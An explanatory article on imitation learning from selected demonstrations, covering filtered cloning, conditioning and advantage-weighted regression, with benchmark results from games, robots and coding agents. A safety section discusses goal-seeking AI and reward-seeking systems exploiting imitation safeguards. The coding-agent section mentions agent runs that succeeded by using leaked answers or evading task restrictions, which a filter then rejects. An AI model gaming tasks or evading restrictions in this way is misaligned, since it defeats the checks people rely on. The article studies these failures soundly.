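# Imitating Only the Best Human Behavior: Filtered and Weighted Demonstrations

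## What does it mean to imitate only the best demonstrations?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of people doing it. Each record is called a demonstration, and it can be a drive, a chess game, an answer to a question, a web page, or the motions of a robot arm that a person controls remotely. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to define good performance in advance. Developers still have to decide whether to train on every available demonstration or only on those that a person or a score has picked out as good. They now mostly train on the selected ones. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, call cloning on curated or filtered data the predominant paradigm for fine-tuning language models and for teaching robots and other control systems by imitation.

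### What plain imitation copies

A demonstration consists of pairs of a state (the situation the person was in) and an action (what the person did there). Training on these pairs produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The simplest training method is behavioral cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as ordinary supervised learning. It treats the recorded action as the correct answer for each state and trains the policy to predict it.

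Behavioral cloning adjusts the policy π to maximize the average of log π(action | state) over all recorded pairs. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the policy that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the short derivation. The probability of a whole drive is the product of the probability of its starting point, the policy's probability of each action, and the probability that the road and the other cars respond as they did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the action terms depend on the policy, so the developer can ignore the other terms and needs no model of traffic. When there are few enough situations to list, the developer can find the solution by counting. If 30 of 100 drivers accelerated at a certain amber light, the cloned policy accelerates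 there with probability 0.3.

How often each behavior occurs among the demonstrators, before any selection, is the demonstrator distribution, D for short. Given enough data, cloning reproduces D, blunders included. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out what follows for performance. They considered several experts, one of whom, chosen at random, responds to each situation. The policy that best fits the resulting data is the plain average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' expected scores, and an average cannot be higher than the highest number in it, so at least one expert always does as well as the clone or better. The proof assumes unlimited data and a system that acts with exactly the probabilities it learned. (A system that takes only its likeliest actions can escape the result.)

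None of this would be a problem if every demonstrator acted optimally, as the textbook account of behavioral cloning assumes, but real collections of human behavior also contain mistakes and bad behavior. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, point out that a language model trained on internet text learns to imitate its falsehoods, insults, leaked personal details and buggy code. Given a prompt that contains poor code, the model is likely to write more poor code, even when the user wants good code. In robotics, *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) starts from demonstrations by ordinary end users, which mix optimal behavior with errors. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, write that policies trained by imitation "at best, can only be as performant as the demonstration data".

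The same worry came up with Tesla's driving software. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, in a passage that Greenspun (2023) reproduces, describes a neural network that learns to choose the car's path from video of Tesla customers driving. Shroff, who worked on the project, said the network would not merely be as good as the average driver "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well." Human graders assessed the clips, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The team also found that the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, so the graders could not reject too many.

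### Discarding, weighting and conditioning

Selecting the best demonstrations requires a score for each one. The score may be a human grade, as at Tesla, the output of another model, or the return, which is the total reward a demonstration earns. A developer can then use the scores in three ways.

The bluntest is to discard everything below a threshold and clone the rest. Light, Liu and Hu (2024), in *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this percentile behavioral cloning when the threshold is set on return so as to keep a chosen percentage of the data. The share that survives is the selected fraction, q; with q = 0.1 the developer keeps the top tenth. Alternatively, the developer can keep more of the data and let the better examples count for more. Both are the same calculation with different numbers in it. They maximize

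Σ w(x) · log π(x)

where the sum runs over the examples x, π(x) is the probability the policy gives to the behavior in the example, and w(x) is the weight the developer assigns to it. Plain cloning sets every weight to 1. Discarding allows only 1 and 0. Weighting allows any number from zero up. An "example" here can be a single action, a stretch of behavior or a whole demonstration, and the choice has consequences: with one weight per drive, a developer who wants to be rid of a single bad turn has to mark down the rest of the drive along with it.

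Giving an example a weight of 2 has the same effect, on average, as adding a second copy of it. Light and his co-authors note that a developer can keep the formula unchanged and draw each example during training with a probability proportional to its weight. Selection is therefore equivalent to plain cloning of a different population, in which each behavior's share is its old share times its weight, rescaled so that the shares add up to one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) arrives at the same form for language models, with the reward as the weight and ordinary fine-tuning as the special case where every reward equals 1.

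Giving bad examples a negative weight can wreck the model during training. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a negative weight lets the objective increase without limit as bad examples become less probable. Dropping those examples gives the objective an upper limit. Korbak and colleagues tested a milder alternative, unlikelihood training, which for low-scoring text raises the total probability of all the other words the model could have produced.

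In practice, discarding and weighting overlap. The robotics experiments in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) use a model that estimates how far along a task is, and score each short chunk of motion by how much that estimate rises. A chunk with an average rise gets a weight of 0.5. A chunk two standard deviations above average gets the full weight of 1, and a chunk two or more standard deviations below average gets zero, so it is discarded. Other schemes never give a weight of zero, such as advantage-weighted regression, which uses an exponential of the advantage. The advantage is how much better an action turns out than the demonstrators' average from the same situation.

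Conditioning keeps every example at full weight. The developer labels each example with its score, trains the policy to predict behavior given the label, and asks for a high score when the system is in use. Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, then generated text after a "good" marker. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) describes a version in which the label is the numerical return. Amin and colleagues chose conditioning for their robots because weighted methods discard or shrink much of the data, "effectively implementing a kind of filtered imitation technique".

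Conditioning is more similar to the other two methods than it looks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action given a "good" label equals its ordinary probability, multiplied by the chance that the action earns the label and divided by the overall chance of earning it in that situation, so conditioning also reweights the actions. If the label is a simple pass or fail and training is perfect, asking for "pass" gives the same policy as discarding the failures. The difference is that a conditioned network also trains on the failures, so a language model still learns grammar and facts from bad text, and a robot policy still learns what cloth looks like from failed attempts.

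Korbak and colleagues compared all three approaches on small language models, each trained to avoid offensive text, personal information or badly styled Python code. Conditioning cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 under plain training to 0.0011. Discarding ranked first or second at reducing unwanted content, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general capability more than any other method. The two weighted objectives improved only slightly on plain training. The models had only 124 million parameters, so the ranking may not carry over to large ones. Amin and colleagues used conditioning at scale, on tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations, and more than doubled the rate at which the robots completed some of the hardest tasks. Their robots also practiced on their own and received human corrections, so the improvement can't be attributed to conditioning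 alone.

### A thousand drives

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded human drives over the same route, sampled from the demonstrator distribution D. To build a fast system, the developer ranks the drives by journey time and clones only the fastest 100, so q = 0.1. The return of a drive is the negative of its journey time.

The drives are ranked only by journey time, so the fastest 100 include some by skilled drivers, some by people who happened to meet green lights, and some by people who sped.

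### Why safety researchers care

Much of the interest in imitation comes from people who worry about AI systems that pursue a goal by any means available. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes argues that there are only two practical ways for a system to accomplish impressive things. It can search for actions that bring about some result, which he thinks makes it ruthless by default. Or it can copy skilled humans, in which case it is not ruthless by default because they are not. Byrnes doubts this protection will last, because he expects developers who want systems that go far beyond human data to eventually turn to goal-seeking methods. His doubt is more a forecast about developers than an objection to imitation.

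In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), the AI company Conjecture proposed systems bounded to a "human-like regime", which would be as safe as humans and for the same reasons. Laws and institutions are designed for agents with roughly human abilities, and people have long experience of how humans fail. The hope of human-like safety also draws people to imitation, but Conjecture wanted to achieve it by building systems from parts that engineers understand, whereas a cloned network is mostly opaque.

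Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) give a formal version in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any credible candidate assigns, and with the remaining probability it hands the decision back to the human. They proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge has an upper limit. In their toy example, the imitator stands in for a travel agent whose fussy clients quit if restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A neural network trained by ordinary behavioral cloning has no such guarantee. Even the idealized imitator's guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so it does not protect against harmful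 things that the demonstrator does often.

An imitator that stays close to human behavior is limited to human ability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to believe that a pure imitator would generalize beyond the humans it copies. An imitator also copies people's failures to exploit patterns in their surroundings. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) tentatively suggests that these failures happen "very often", even when a pattern is 99 percent likely to be real on the evidence people have.

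Selection is meant to recover some of that performance by moving the system away from ordinary human behavior. This raises two questions. The first is whether the result is still human-bounded, meaning limited, in some sense that needs specifying, to what human demonstrators do. This is unclear even before selection. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects that developers train language models to imitate almost all written text, so a model can draw on a wider range of knowledge than any single person has and act on it faster.

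The system may also be exploiting the score. Qin and Springenberg show that, at least where reward is sparse, fine-tuning on curated data maximizes a lower bound on the objective of reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn reward. A developer who filters demonstrations is therefore already optimizing for the score to some degree, and the score may be a poor measure of what the developer wants.

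Staying close to an imitator may not be much of a safeguard under that kind of pressure. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied the common practice of training a language model for reward while penalizing it for drifting from an imitative base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on the direction of comparison. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) explains that cloning minimizes the divergence from the expert to the policy. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a chance of one in a thousand. The divergence is about 0.001 in the direction that cloning minimizes, but infinite in the other. In unfamiliar situations, a careful imitator has to leave such small chances open because it has too little evidence to rule them out,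 and a reward-seeking system can amplify them while incurring little penalty. Cohen and his colleagues proved this for an idealized imitator and found a milder form of it in a real language model. Filtering recorded demonstrations is gentler because a person produced every example that is kept. How much gentler depends on how strictly the developer selects and on what the score leaves out.

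## How does filtered behavioral cloning work, and when does it help?

Filtered behavioral cloning puts a sorting step in front of ordinary cloning. The developer

1. gives every demonstration a score, usually its return
2. ranks the demonstrations and finds the threshold b that a fraction q of them reach
3. discards every demonstration that scores below b
4. runs behavioral cloning on the rest.

When the score is pass or fail, the developer doesn't choose q, because q is the share of demonstrations that passed.

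*Decision Transformer* (2021), a paper on controlling games and robots with the kind of network used for language models, selects data slightly differently. It ranks time steps by the return of the run they belong to and keeps the top X percent, so a long run uses up more of that X percent than a short one.

### Whole demonstrations or single actions

Filtering whole demonstrations keeps the bad turns in fast drives and discards the good turns in slow ones. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports the same problem in its data for training agents to operate apps through the screen, where successful runs contain wrong actions and failed runs contain right ones. Its method uses one model to check whether each step fits the plan and another to check whether the agent carried it out correctly, then removes the bad steps from both successful and failed runs.

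*SWE-MeM* (2026) filters at both levels for coding agents. It discards every run whose code fails the tests, then masks the faulty steps in the remaining runs, giving them zero weight while still training on the sound steps. Terminology varies across papers. *WebSTAR* (2025) uses "filtered behavior cloning" for the single-action version, and describes keeping only successful runs as the dominant strategy for computer-use agents.

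Single actions are harder to score because an action's value depends on what follows it, and selecting them individually can leave gaps in the data. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, scored each action in a set of robot demonstrations by how much training on it would help the robot predict a few known good demonstrations. Keeping only the highest-scoring actions gave them many examples of the moment of grasping but removed much of the reaching that comes before it. They got better results when they averaged the scores within each demonstration and kept or dropped it whole. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, found almost no difference between filtering whole demonstrations (94.4 percent success) and filtering short chunks (93.4 percent) on a simulated task of fitting a nut over a peg. They expect filtering by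 chunk to help more on long tasks, where discarding a whole demonstration wastes more good material.

### What a smaller q buys and what it costs

Suppose the journey times of the same 1,000 drives follow a bell curve with an average of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, and that in 20 of the drives the driver had to pull over for an ambulance.

| q | Drives kept | Average journey time | Expected ambulance drives | Chance of keeping none |
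|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30.0 min | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 26.8 min | 10 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 23.0 min | 2 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 19.3 min | 0.2 | 82% |

The last two columns are accurate only if the ambulance made no difference to the ranking. Pulling over takes time, so the fastest drives would contain even fewer of these cases. A system cloned from the fastest ten would probably have no example of what to do.

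Having fewer drives also makes the clone less accurate in common situations, because it has to estimate how often drivers take each action. If 30 percent of fast drivers accelerate at a certain amber light, an estimate of that share is typically off by about 2 percentage points with 500 drives and about 14 with 10.

For bell-shaped scores, a short formula gives the benefit. The average true quality of the demonstrations kept is

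μ + ρ · σ · m(q)

where μ is the average quality of all the demonstrations, σ is their standard deviation, and ρ is the correlation between the score and true quality. The last factor, m(q), depends only on how strict the filter is: 0.80 at q = 0.5, 1.75 at q = 0.1 and 2.67 at q = 0.01. So discarding the slower half of the drives already buys almost a third of what discarding 99 percent of them buys. The cost has no such formula. It depends on how many examples remain and how many the task requires, which developers mostly learn by trying.

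### Percentile cloning on benchmark data

Early tests mostly used recordings of software agents, which researchers can produce at any level of skill. *Decision Transformer* reports results for cloning the top 10, 25, 40 and 100 percent of the data from eight sets of simulated robot runs. On a scale where 100 is an expert's score, the averages were 56.7, 52.7, 49.4 and 39.5, respectively, so the strictest filter did best.

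All of the gain in that average came from the four datasets with a wide range of skill. These contained the training history of an agent, from its first clumsy attempts up to mediocre play. On them, cloning the top tenth of the data scored about 54, while cloning all of it scored about 19. A single mediocre policy had produced the other four datasets, where cloning the top tenth scored about 60 and cloning the full data about 61.

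The same paper tested four Atari video games with far less data, using 500,000 time steps from a recording of 50 million. Filtering hurt in every game. On a scale where 100 is a professional player's score, training on the top tenth of the data scored 28.5 in Breakout, compared with 138.9 for training on all of it, although Breakout results varied a lot between training runs. In Pong, the scores were 2.5 and 85.2.

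In a third experiment, filtering worked well even on poor data. An agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key and later reach a door, and the training data were 1,000 random walks. Cloning all of them gave a success rate of 1.4 percent, and cloning only the successful ones gave 69.9 percent. Random walking succeeds about 3 percent of the time, so the filter probably kept only about thirty walks. With 10,000 walks, the success rate rose to 95.1 percent.

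In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison that included human demonstrations. They kept the top tenth of runs by return, except in the maze tasks, where they kept every run that reached the goal.

| Task and dataset | What the data contain | All data | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, random | Random actions | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Walking robots, medium | One mediocre policy | 56.9 | 58.1 |
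| Walking robots, medium-replay | An agent's training history | 26.9 | 59.7 |
| Walking robots, medium-expert | Mediocre and expert runs | 71.7 | 104.3 |
| Mazes | Imperfect runs, some of which reach the goal | 16.7 | 41.4 |
| Kitchen, complete | People doing every task in order | 65.0 | 4.0 |
| Kitchen, mixed | People doing various tasks, never all in order | 51.5 | 40.0 |
| Kitchen, partial | People, some of whom do every task in order | 38.0 | 66.0 |

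The walking-robot rows show the same pattern as before, with a more carefully tuned baseline. On one dataset, plain cloning scored 36.6 here and only 4.3 in *Decision Transformer*, so that paper probably overstates the benefit of filtering somewhat. The random data show that filtering is also limited by the quality of the runs, because the top tenth won't be good if none of them are.

The kitchen rows, which use human demonstrations, are the most informative. In the "complete" dataset, every demonstration completes the whole task, so their returns barely differ. The dataset was also small, and discarding 90% of it severely hurt performance. In the "partial" dataset, only some demonstrations complete the whole task, and selecting those raised the score from 38 to 66.

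### Human replays of StarCraft II

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test on human behavior, cloning recorded games of StarCraft II, a strategy game that people play online for a rating. Of nearly 5 million games, they kept those by players rated above 3500, the top 22 percent, so even their full dataset was already filtered by skill. Each game counts as two episodes, one per player. They measured the cloned players' win rate against a strong built-in computer opponent.

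| Main training data | Episodes | Fine-tuning data | Episodes | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | none | | 84% |
| Rated above 6000 | 64,894 | none | | 65% |
| Rated above 6000, wins only | 32,447 | none | | 51% |
| Rated above 3500 | 2,776,466 | Rated above 6200, wins only | 21,836 | 89% |

Training only on the best players made the system worse, and keeping only their wins made it worse still. Both filters were harsh, with q of about 0.023 and 0.012 relative to the full dataset. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on fewer episodes without picking the best ones. A tenth of the data did nearly as well as all of it, but much smaller sets did not. A filter that kept the best tenth might therefore have beaten the full dataset. The published comparison doesn't include such a filter, and it uses only one trained model per setting.

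Another reason not to read the 84 percent as the result of imitating average players is that every model received the player's rating as an input, and the researchers set it to the maximum when the system played. Setting the rating this way is a form of conditioning on a target score.

Training on everything and then fine-tuning on the best did better than either alone. Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training; here it used a tenth as many observations and made smaller adjustments to the network. Fine-tuning on 21,836 episodes raised the win rate to 89 percent, while training only on a larger set of 32,447 gave 51 percent. This is probably because the first round covers the enormous range of situations the game can produce, and the second only has to shift the system's choices. If a situation never appears in the best games, the system can still use what it learned from everyone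 else's. Fine-tuning also helped the original AlphaStar system. Its networks that specialized in one of the game's three races won 82 percent of games against the same opponent before fine-tuning and 94 percent after it.

### Choosing demonstrations for robots

*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2022) tested filtering on a physical robot arm. For three simple tasks, the researchers cloned the top 90 percent of the runs. For the hardest task, picking up a glass lid and placing it on a chopping board, they tried the top 50, 70 and 90 percent. Cloning all the runs gave a higher average score on every task. On the lid task it scored 0.818, against 0.723 for the top half and 0.789 for the milder filters. Scores varied between trials by more than these differences, so the safest reading is that filtering did not help. Filtering had little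 chance to help because the demonstrations came from a hand-written script and most were near-optimal.

Human demonstrations vary much more, and recent work scores them by whether they resemble the robot's own successes or failures. Chen and colleagues started with demonstrations that had all succeeded, but some used techniques that work for a person controlling the robot and not for the robot acting alone, such as gripping a spoon by the edge of its bowl. To find these, the researchers trained a policy on all the demonstrations, let the robot try the task about 100 times, and trained a small classifier to tell its successful attempts from its failures. They then dropped the demonstrations that the classifier labeled as failures. Retraining on the rest raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points on four real tasks, with 30 trials for each result. They had deliberately collected a mix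 of techniques, so the gain may be smaller on a more uniform dataset.

In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) also let the robot practice first, then estimated how much each demonstration had raised or lowered its chance of success. On a standard collection of human demonstrations with quality labels, policies trained on the demonstrations they selected this way did as well as or better than policies trained on those with the best labels. The demonstrations people judge most skillful are evidently not always the most useful for training.

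In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid into place, and one third showed it being lifted. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked. The policy trained on all the demonstrations failed every time. Methods that scored demonstrations by how consistent they looked did not fix the problem, because they gave higher scores to the sliding ones, which varied less. Selecting demonstrations by their effect on success raised the success rate to between 84 and 88 percent, but it used practice runs with the altered bin, which a developer may not have.

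This work gives no single rule for how much data to discard. On a two-armed transport task, Agia and colleagues beat the benchmark's official policy with less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. About 15 percent of the data was enough for an easy lifting task, but removing almost any demonstration hurt performance on a peg task. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) reports a gain from filtering on a peg task of the same name, so the right amount to discard may depend on the learning system as well as the data. The same paper reports that dropping half the demonstrations usually helped on real robots, but that the full data did slightly better at putting a pen in a cup. It suggests that a harder task needs more examples, even poor ones, for the network to learn to interpret its visual input.

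Consistent with the StarCraft result, Chen and colleagues recommend their filter for the last stage of training but advise against it for pretraining, where a wide range of examples may help. Filtering can still help after broad pretraining. When Agia and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained robot model, it performed better if trained on the selected demonstrations than on the unselected ones.

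### Computer-use and coding agents

*OpenCUA* (2025) describes AgentNet, the main human dataset for agents that operate a computer, which contains about 22,600 recordings of people working on their own computers. Annotators could review and edit each recording before submitting it, and the project rejected tasks of fewer than five steps. According to *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), however, the dataset keeps people's misclicks and typos and attaches a written reflection to every step. Keeping and labeling these errors preserves some of the recovery behavior that a filter would remove.

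Most filtering in this field works on recordings of other AI agents, but it raises the same question of what to score. *ClawTrack* (2026) gives the cleanest comparison, because its two training sets each had 5,000 runs and differed only in quality. One was a random sample of runs that reached the right result. The other held the top 5,000 of about 20,000 runs, ranked by how well the agent had worked along the way. Models of three sizes all did better when trained on the second set, with gains of 10, 16 and 19 points in how often they solved a task at least once in three attempts.

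*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports mixed results for agents that learn to train other models. Selecting runs by the agent's behavior gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for selecting by outcome. Selecting by outcome improved results in eight of the 12 test settings, compared with seven for selecting by behavior, but in two settings its agent never completed a successful training run.

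*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) drops the requirement that runs succeed. A language model reviews each run, rejects those that succeeded by using leaked answers or evading the task's restrictions, and keeps unfinished ones whose steps follow from the evidence. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, argues for keeping some failures because successful runs alone may not teach an agent to diagnose a problem and adapt.

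### When filtering pays

Filtering helps most when the demonstrations vary widely in quality. In the formula above, when σ is small, filtering gains little at any q, even with a good score. Light and colleagues cloned recordings of a single trained agent in three small video games, and no filtering percentage from 10 to 100 was consistently best.

Filtering must also leave enough demonstrations for the variety of situations in the task. Thirty walks were enough for a grid with a key and a door, while 32,447 games were too few for StarCraft II. A developer with too few top demonstrations can still train on all the data first, then fine-tune on the top demonstrations.

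The score has to be reliable, and it may not be even when it is based on real successes and failures. Chen and colleagues checked their classifier against attempts from a different stage of the robot's training. Without that check, the classifier learned the quirks of one batch of attempts, so average success on the simulated peg task fell from 94.4 to 88.5 percent, and on one mix of demonstrations from 94.5 to 81.3 percent. A score can also reward demonstrations that succeeded by luck.

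Even when all three conditions hold, the right q is hard to know in advance. *Decision Transformer* calls percentile cloning unrealistic as a practical method because finding the best percentage requires training at several percentages and running each resulting policy in the environment. That is easy in a video game, but with the 1,000 drives it means testing the policy cloned from ten of them on the road, or in a simulator good enough to include the ambulance.

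## How does advantage-weighted regression work?

A filter that keeps the top tenth gives the 100th-fastest drive full weight and the 101st none. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) replaces this cutoff with a smooth curve and scores single actions instead of whole drives. Each recorded action gets the weight exp(A/β), where A is its advantage and β is the temperature, a positive number the developer chooses. An action that turns out as well as the demonstrators' average gets a weight of 1. Better actions get more weight, and worse ones get less but never zero.

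Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, built the method from two supervised learning steps. The first fits a value function, V(s), which predicts the average return from situation s onward. The second clones the recorded actions, using V to calculate each one's weight. An earlier method, reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal published in 2007, put the return itself in the exponent without subtracting V. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, name MARWIL, a 2018 method, as the first version of the deep-learning era. MARWIL weighted examples by their estimated advantage, in settings such as robot soccer and multiplayer battle games.

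### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential is the solution to a specific problem: do as much better than the demonstrators as possible without moving too far from them. Let μ(a|s) be the demonstrators' policy and π(a|s) the new one. The gain in expected return from switching to π equals the average advantage of the actions π takes, over the situations π gets into. Those situations depend on π itself, which makes the average hard to calculate, so Peng and colleagues use the situations in the recorded data instead. This is a good approximation only while π stays close to μ. They therefore limit the distance between the two, measured by the KL divergence, which in one situation is

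KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(a|s) · log( π(a|s) / μ(a|s) )

where the sum runs over the possible actions. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if π ever takes an action that μ never takes.

The task is now to maximize the average advantage while keeping the average divergence below some limit ε. The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price, β, on each unit of divergence. In each situation, the developer then maximizes

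Σ π(a|s) · A(s,a) − β · KL(π‖μ)

over all policies whose probabilities add up to one. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so A(s,a) − β · log( π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp( A(s,a)/β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The temperature is therefore the price of departing from the demonstrators, and a tighter limit means a higher temperature. In principle the developer would work out the β that matches a chosen ε. Peng and colleagues found that simply fixing β works too.

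The last step turns this formula into a trained network. Training minimizes KL(π*‖π), the divergence in the direction that ordinary cloning uses. The parts that don't involve π drop out, and what remains is to maximize the average, over the recorded pairs, of

exp( A(s,a)/β ) · log π(a|s)

This is cloning with weights. The factor μ has disappeared because each action already appears in the data as often as the demonstrators took it. Peng and colleagues also leave out Z(s), which affects how much each situation counts in training but not which policy is best within it.

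The limit on KL(π‖μ) prevents the exact solution from ever taking an action that no demonstrator would take. A network fitted to that solution can still assign such actions a small probability, as any policy trained by behavioral cloning can.

### Three lanes

Suppose drivers approaching a junction choose the left lane with probability 0.2, the middle lane with 0.5 and the right lane with 0.3. The left lane is a minute faster than average, the middle lane takes the average time, and the right lane is a minute slower, so their advantages are +1, 0 and −1.

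At β = 1, the weights are e, 1 and 1/e, or about 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Multiplying them by the drivers' probabilities gives 0.544, 0.5 and 0.110, which add up to 1.154. Dividing each product by that total gives the new policy.

| Temperature β | Left | Middle | Right | Average advantage | KL from the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (plain cloning) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.002 |
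| 1 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.956 | 0.044 | 0.0005 | 0.96 | 1.39 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

At a high temperature, all the weights are close to 1, and AWR becomes plain cloning. As the temperature falls toward zero, the policy converges to the highest-scoring action in the data, even if few drivers chose it. It can't choose a fourth lane that no driver used, because that lane has μ = 0, and multiplying zero by any weight gives zero.

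The advantages in the table average −0.1 across the drivers, while exact advantages would average zero. The table is still right, because adding the same amount to all three advantages multiplies every weight by the same factor, which Z(s) cancels. For the same reason, subtracting V(s) from the return makes no difference within a situation, but it matters a great deal between situations. A driver 5 minutes from the destination has a return of about −5, and one 15 minutes away has a return of about −15. With the raw return in the exponent and β = 1, the first driver's actions would count about 22,000 times as much, and the network would learn little except how to drive the end of the route.

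Peng and colleagues tested this by removing V, which noticeably hurt performance. On a simulated walking robot, AWR reached a final score of 5,813 and reward-weighted regression reached 406, though AWR also benefited from reusing old data. In these tests, the agents practiced and retrained repeatedly. They also trained AWR on fixed recordings of other trained agents, with one million time steps per task, which is closer to learning from demonstrations. The resulting policies did about as well as the recorded agents or better.

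### Estimating the advantage

The developer has to estimate the advantages, and this is much of the difficulty of AWR. The simplest estimate is the observed return after an action minus V(s). If the value function predicts another 23 minutes from the junction and a driver in the left lane arrives after 21, the estimated advantage is +2. But those 21 minutes also include delays from traffic lights and delivery vans after the junction, so the 2-minute difference may not be due to the choice of lane.

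This luck doesn't average out over many drivers, because the exponential raises the weight of lucky drives more than it lowers the weight of unlucky ones. Suppose a fourth lane saves two minutes half the time and loses two minutes the other half, so its true advantage is zero. At β = 1, the lucky drives get a weight of 7.39 and the unlucky ones 0.14, for an average of 3.76. A lane that reliably saves a minute gets only 2.72, so AWR favors gambles when its scores are raw outcomes.

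Peng and colleagues reduce the noise with a method called TD(λ), which blends the rewards that followed an action with the value function's predictions for later situations. Raw returns gave somewhat worse results in their tests. Another shortcut is to look only one step ahead and use the rise in predicted value, V(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next situation. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses this version of AWR, and warns that the estimate is too optimistic when chance plays a part, because it assumes the action caused whatever came next. For example, if a driver changes lanes just as the light turns green, the estimate credits the lane change for the green light.

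Grigsby and Qi instead train a second network to predict the return after an action. They compare its prediction for the recorded action with its average prediction for four actions drawn from the policy being trained, so their advantage measures improvement over that policy, not over the demonstrators. They chose this because raw returns undervalue good actions in poor data, such as a good move by a bad driver who later misses the exit.

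### Why developers cap the weights

At β = 0.25, an action with an estimated advantage of three minutes gets a weight of e¹², or about 163,000. That action would dominate its training batch, and the resulting update could badly damage the network. Peng and colleagues therefore clip the weights, or cap them at a fixed maximum.

The cap protects the solution but also changes it. With a cap of 20 and β = 0.25, every action that saves more than about 45 seconds gets the same weight, so AWR no longer distinguishes the good ones from the excellent ones. Grigsby and Qi note that at sharp settings their clipped weights begin to behave like a yes-or-no filter.

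### Filtering as a weak form of reinforcement learning

AWR starts from a reinforcement learning problem and ends up as weighted cloning. Qin and Springenberg go the other way, from filtered cloning to the lower bound on expected reward mentioned earlier. Their derivation is short. Let τ be a whole demonstration, and let its reward R(τ) be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward of a policy π, written in terms of the demonstrators' data, is

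J(π) = Σ μ(τ) · [ π(τ)/μ(τ) ] · R(τ)

The ratio in brackets is how many times more often the new policy produces τ than the demonstrators did. This rewriting requires that π never does anything the demonstrators never do. For any positive number x, x is at least 1 + log x, with equality only at x = 1. Replacing the ratio x by 1 + log x therefore gives

J(π) ≥ Σ μ(τ) · R(τ) · log π(τ) + a constant

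Failed demonstrations have R = 0, so they contribute nothing to the sum. The sum is then the log probability of the successful demonstrations, which is the objective that filtered cloning maximizes.

The bound is exact when the policy matches the demonstrators and loosens as the policy diverges from them. If the policy produces some success ten times as often as they did, that success counts for ten times as much in the actual reward, but the bound multiplies its weight by only 1 + log 10, or about 3.3. If the policy stops producing one kind of success altogether, it might lose little actual reward, but the logarithm goes to minus infinity. Filtered cloning therefore has to keep reproducing every kind of success in the data, including lucky ones.

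A toy example by Qin and Springenberg shows how imitating only successful demonstrations can fall short of the best policy. An agent can pull one of two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. The demonstrators choose at random, so after filtering for success, two thirds of the remaining examples are pulls of the right lever. The clone pulls right two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, which is better than the demonstrators' 3/4 but less than the 1 it would earn by always pulling right.

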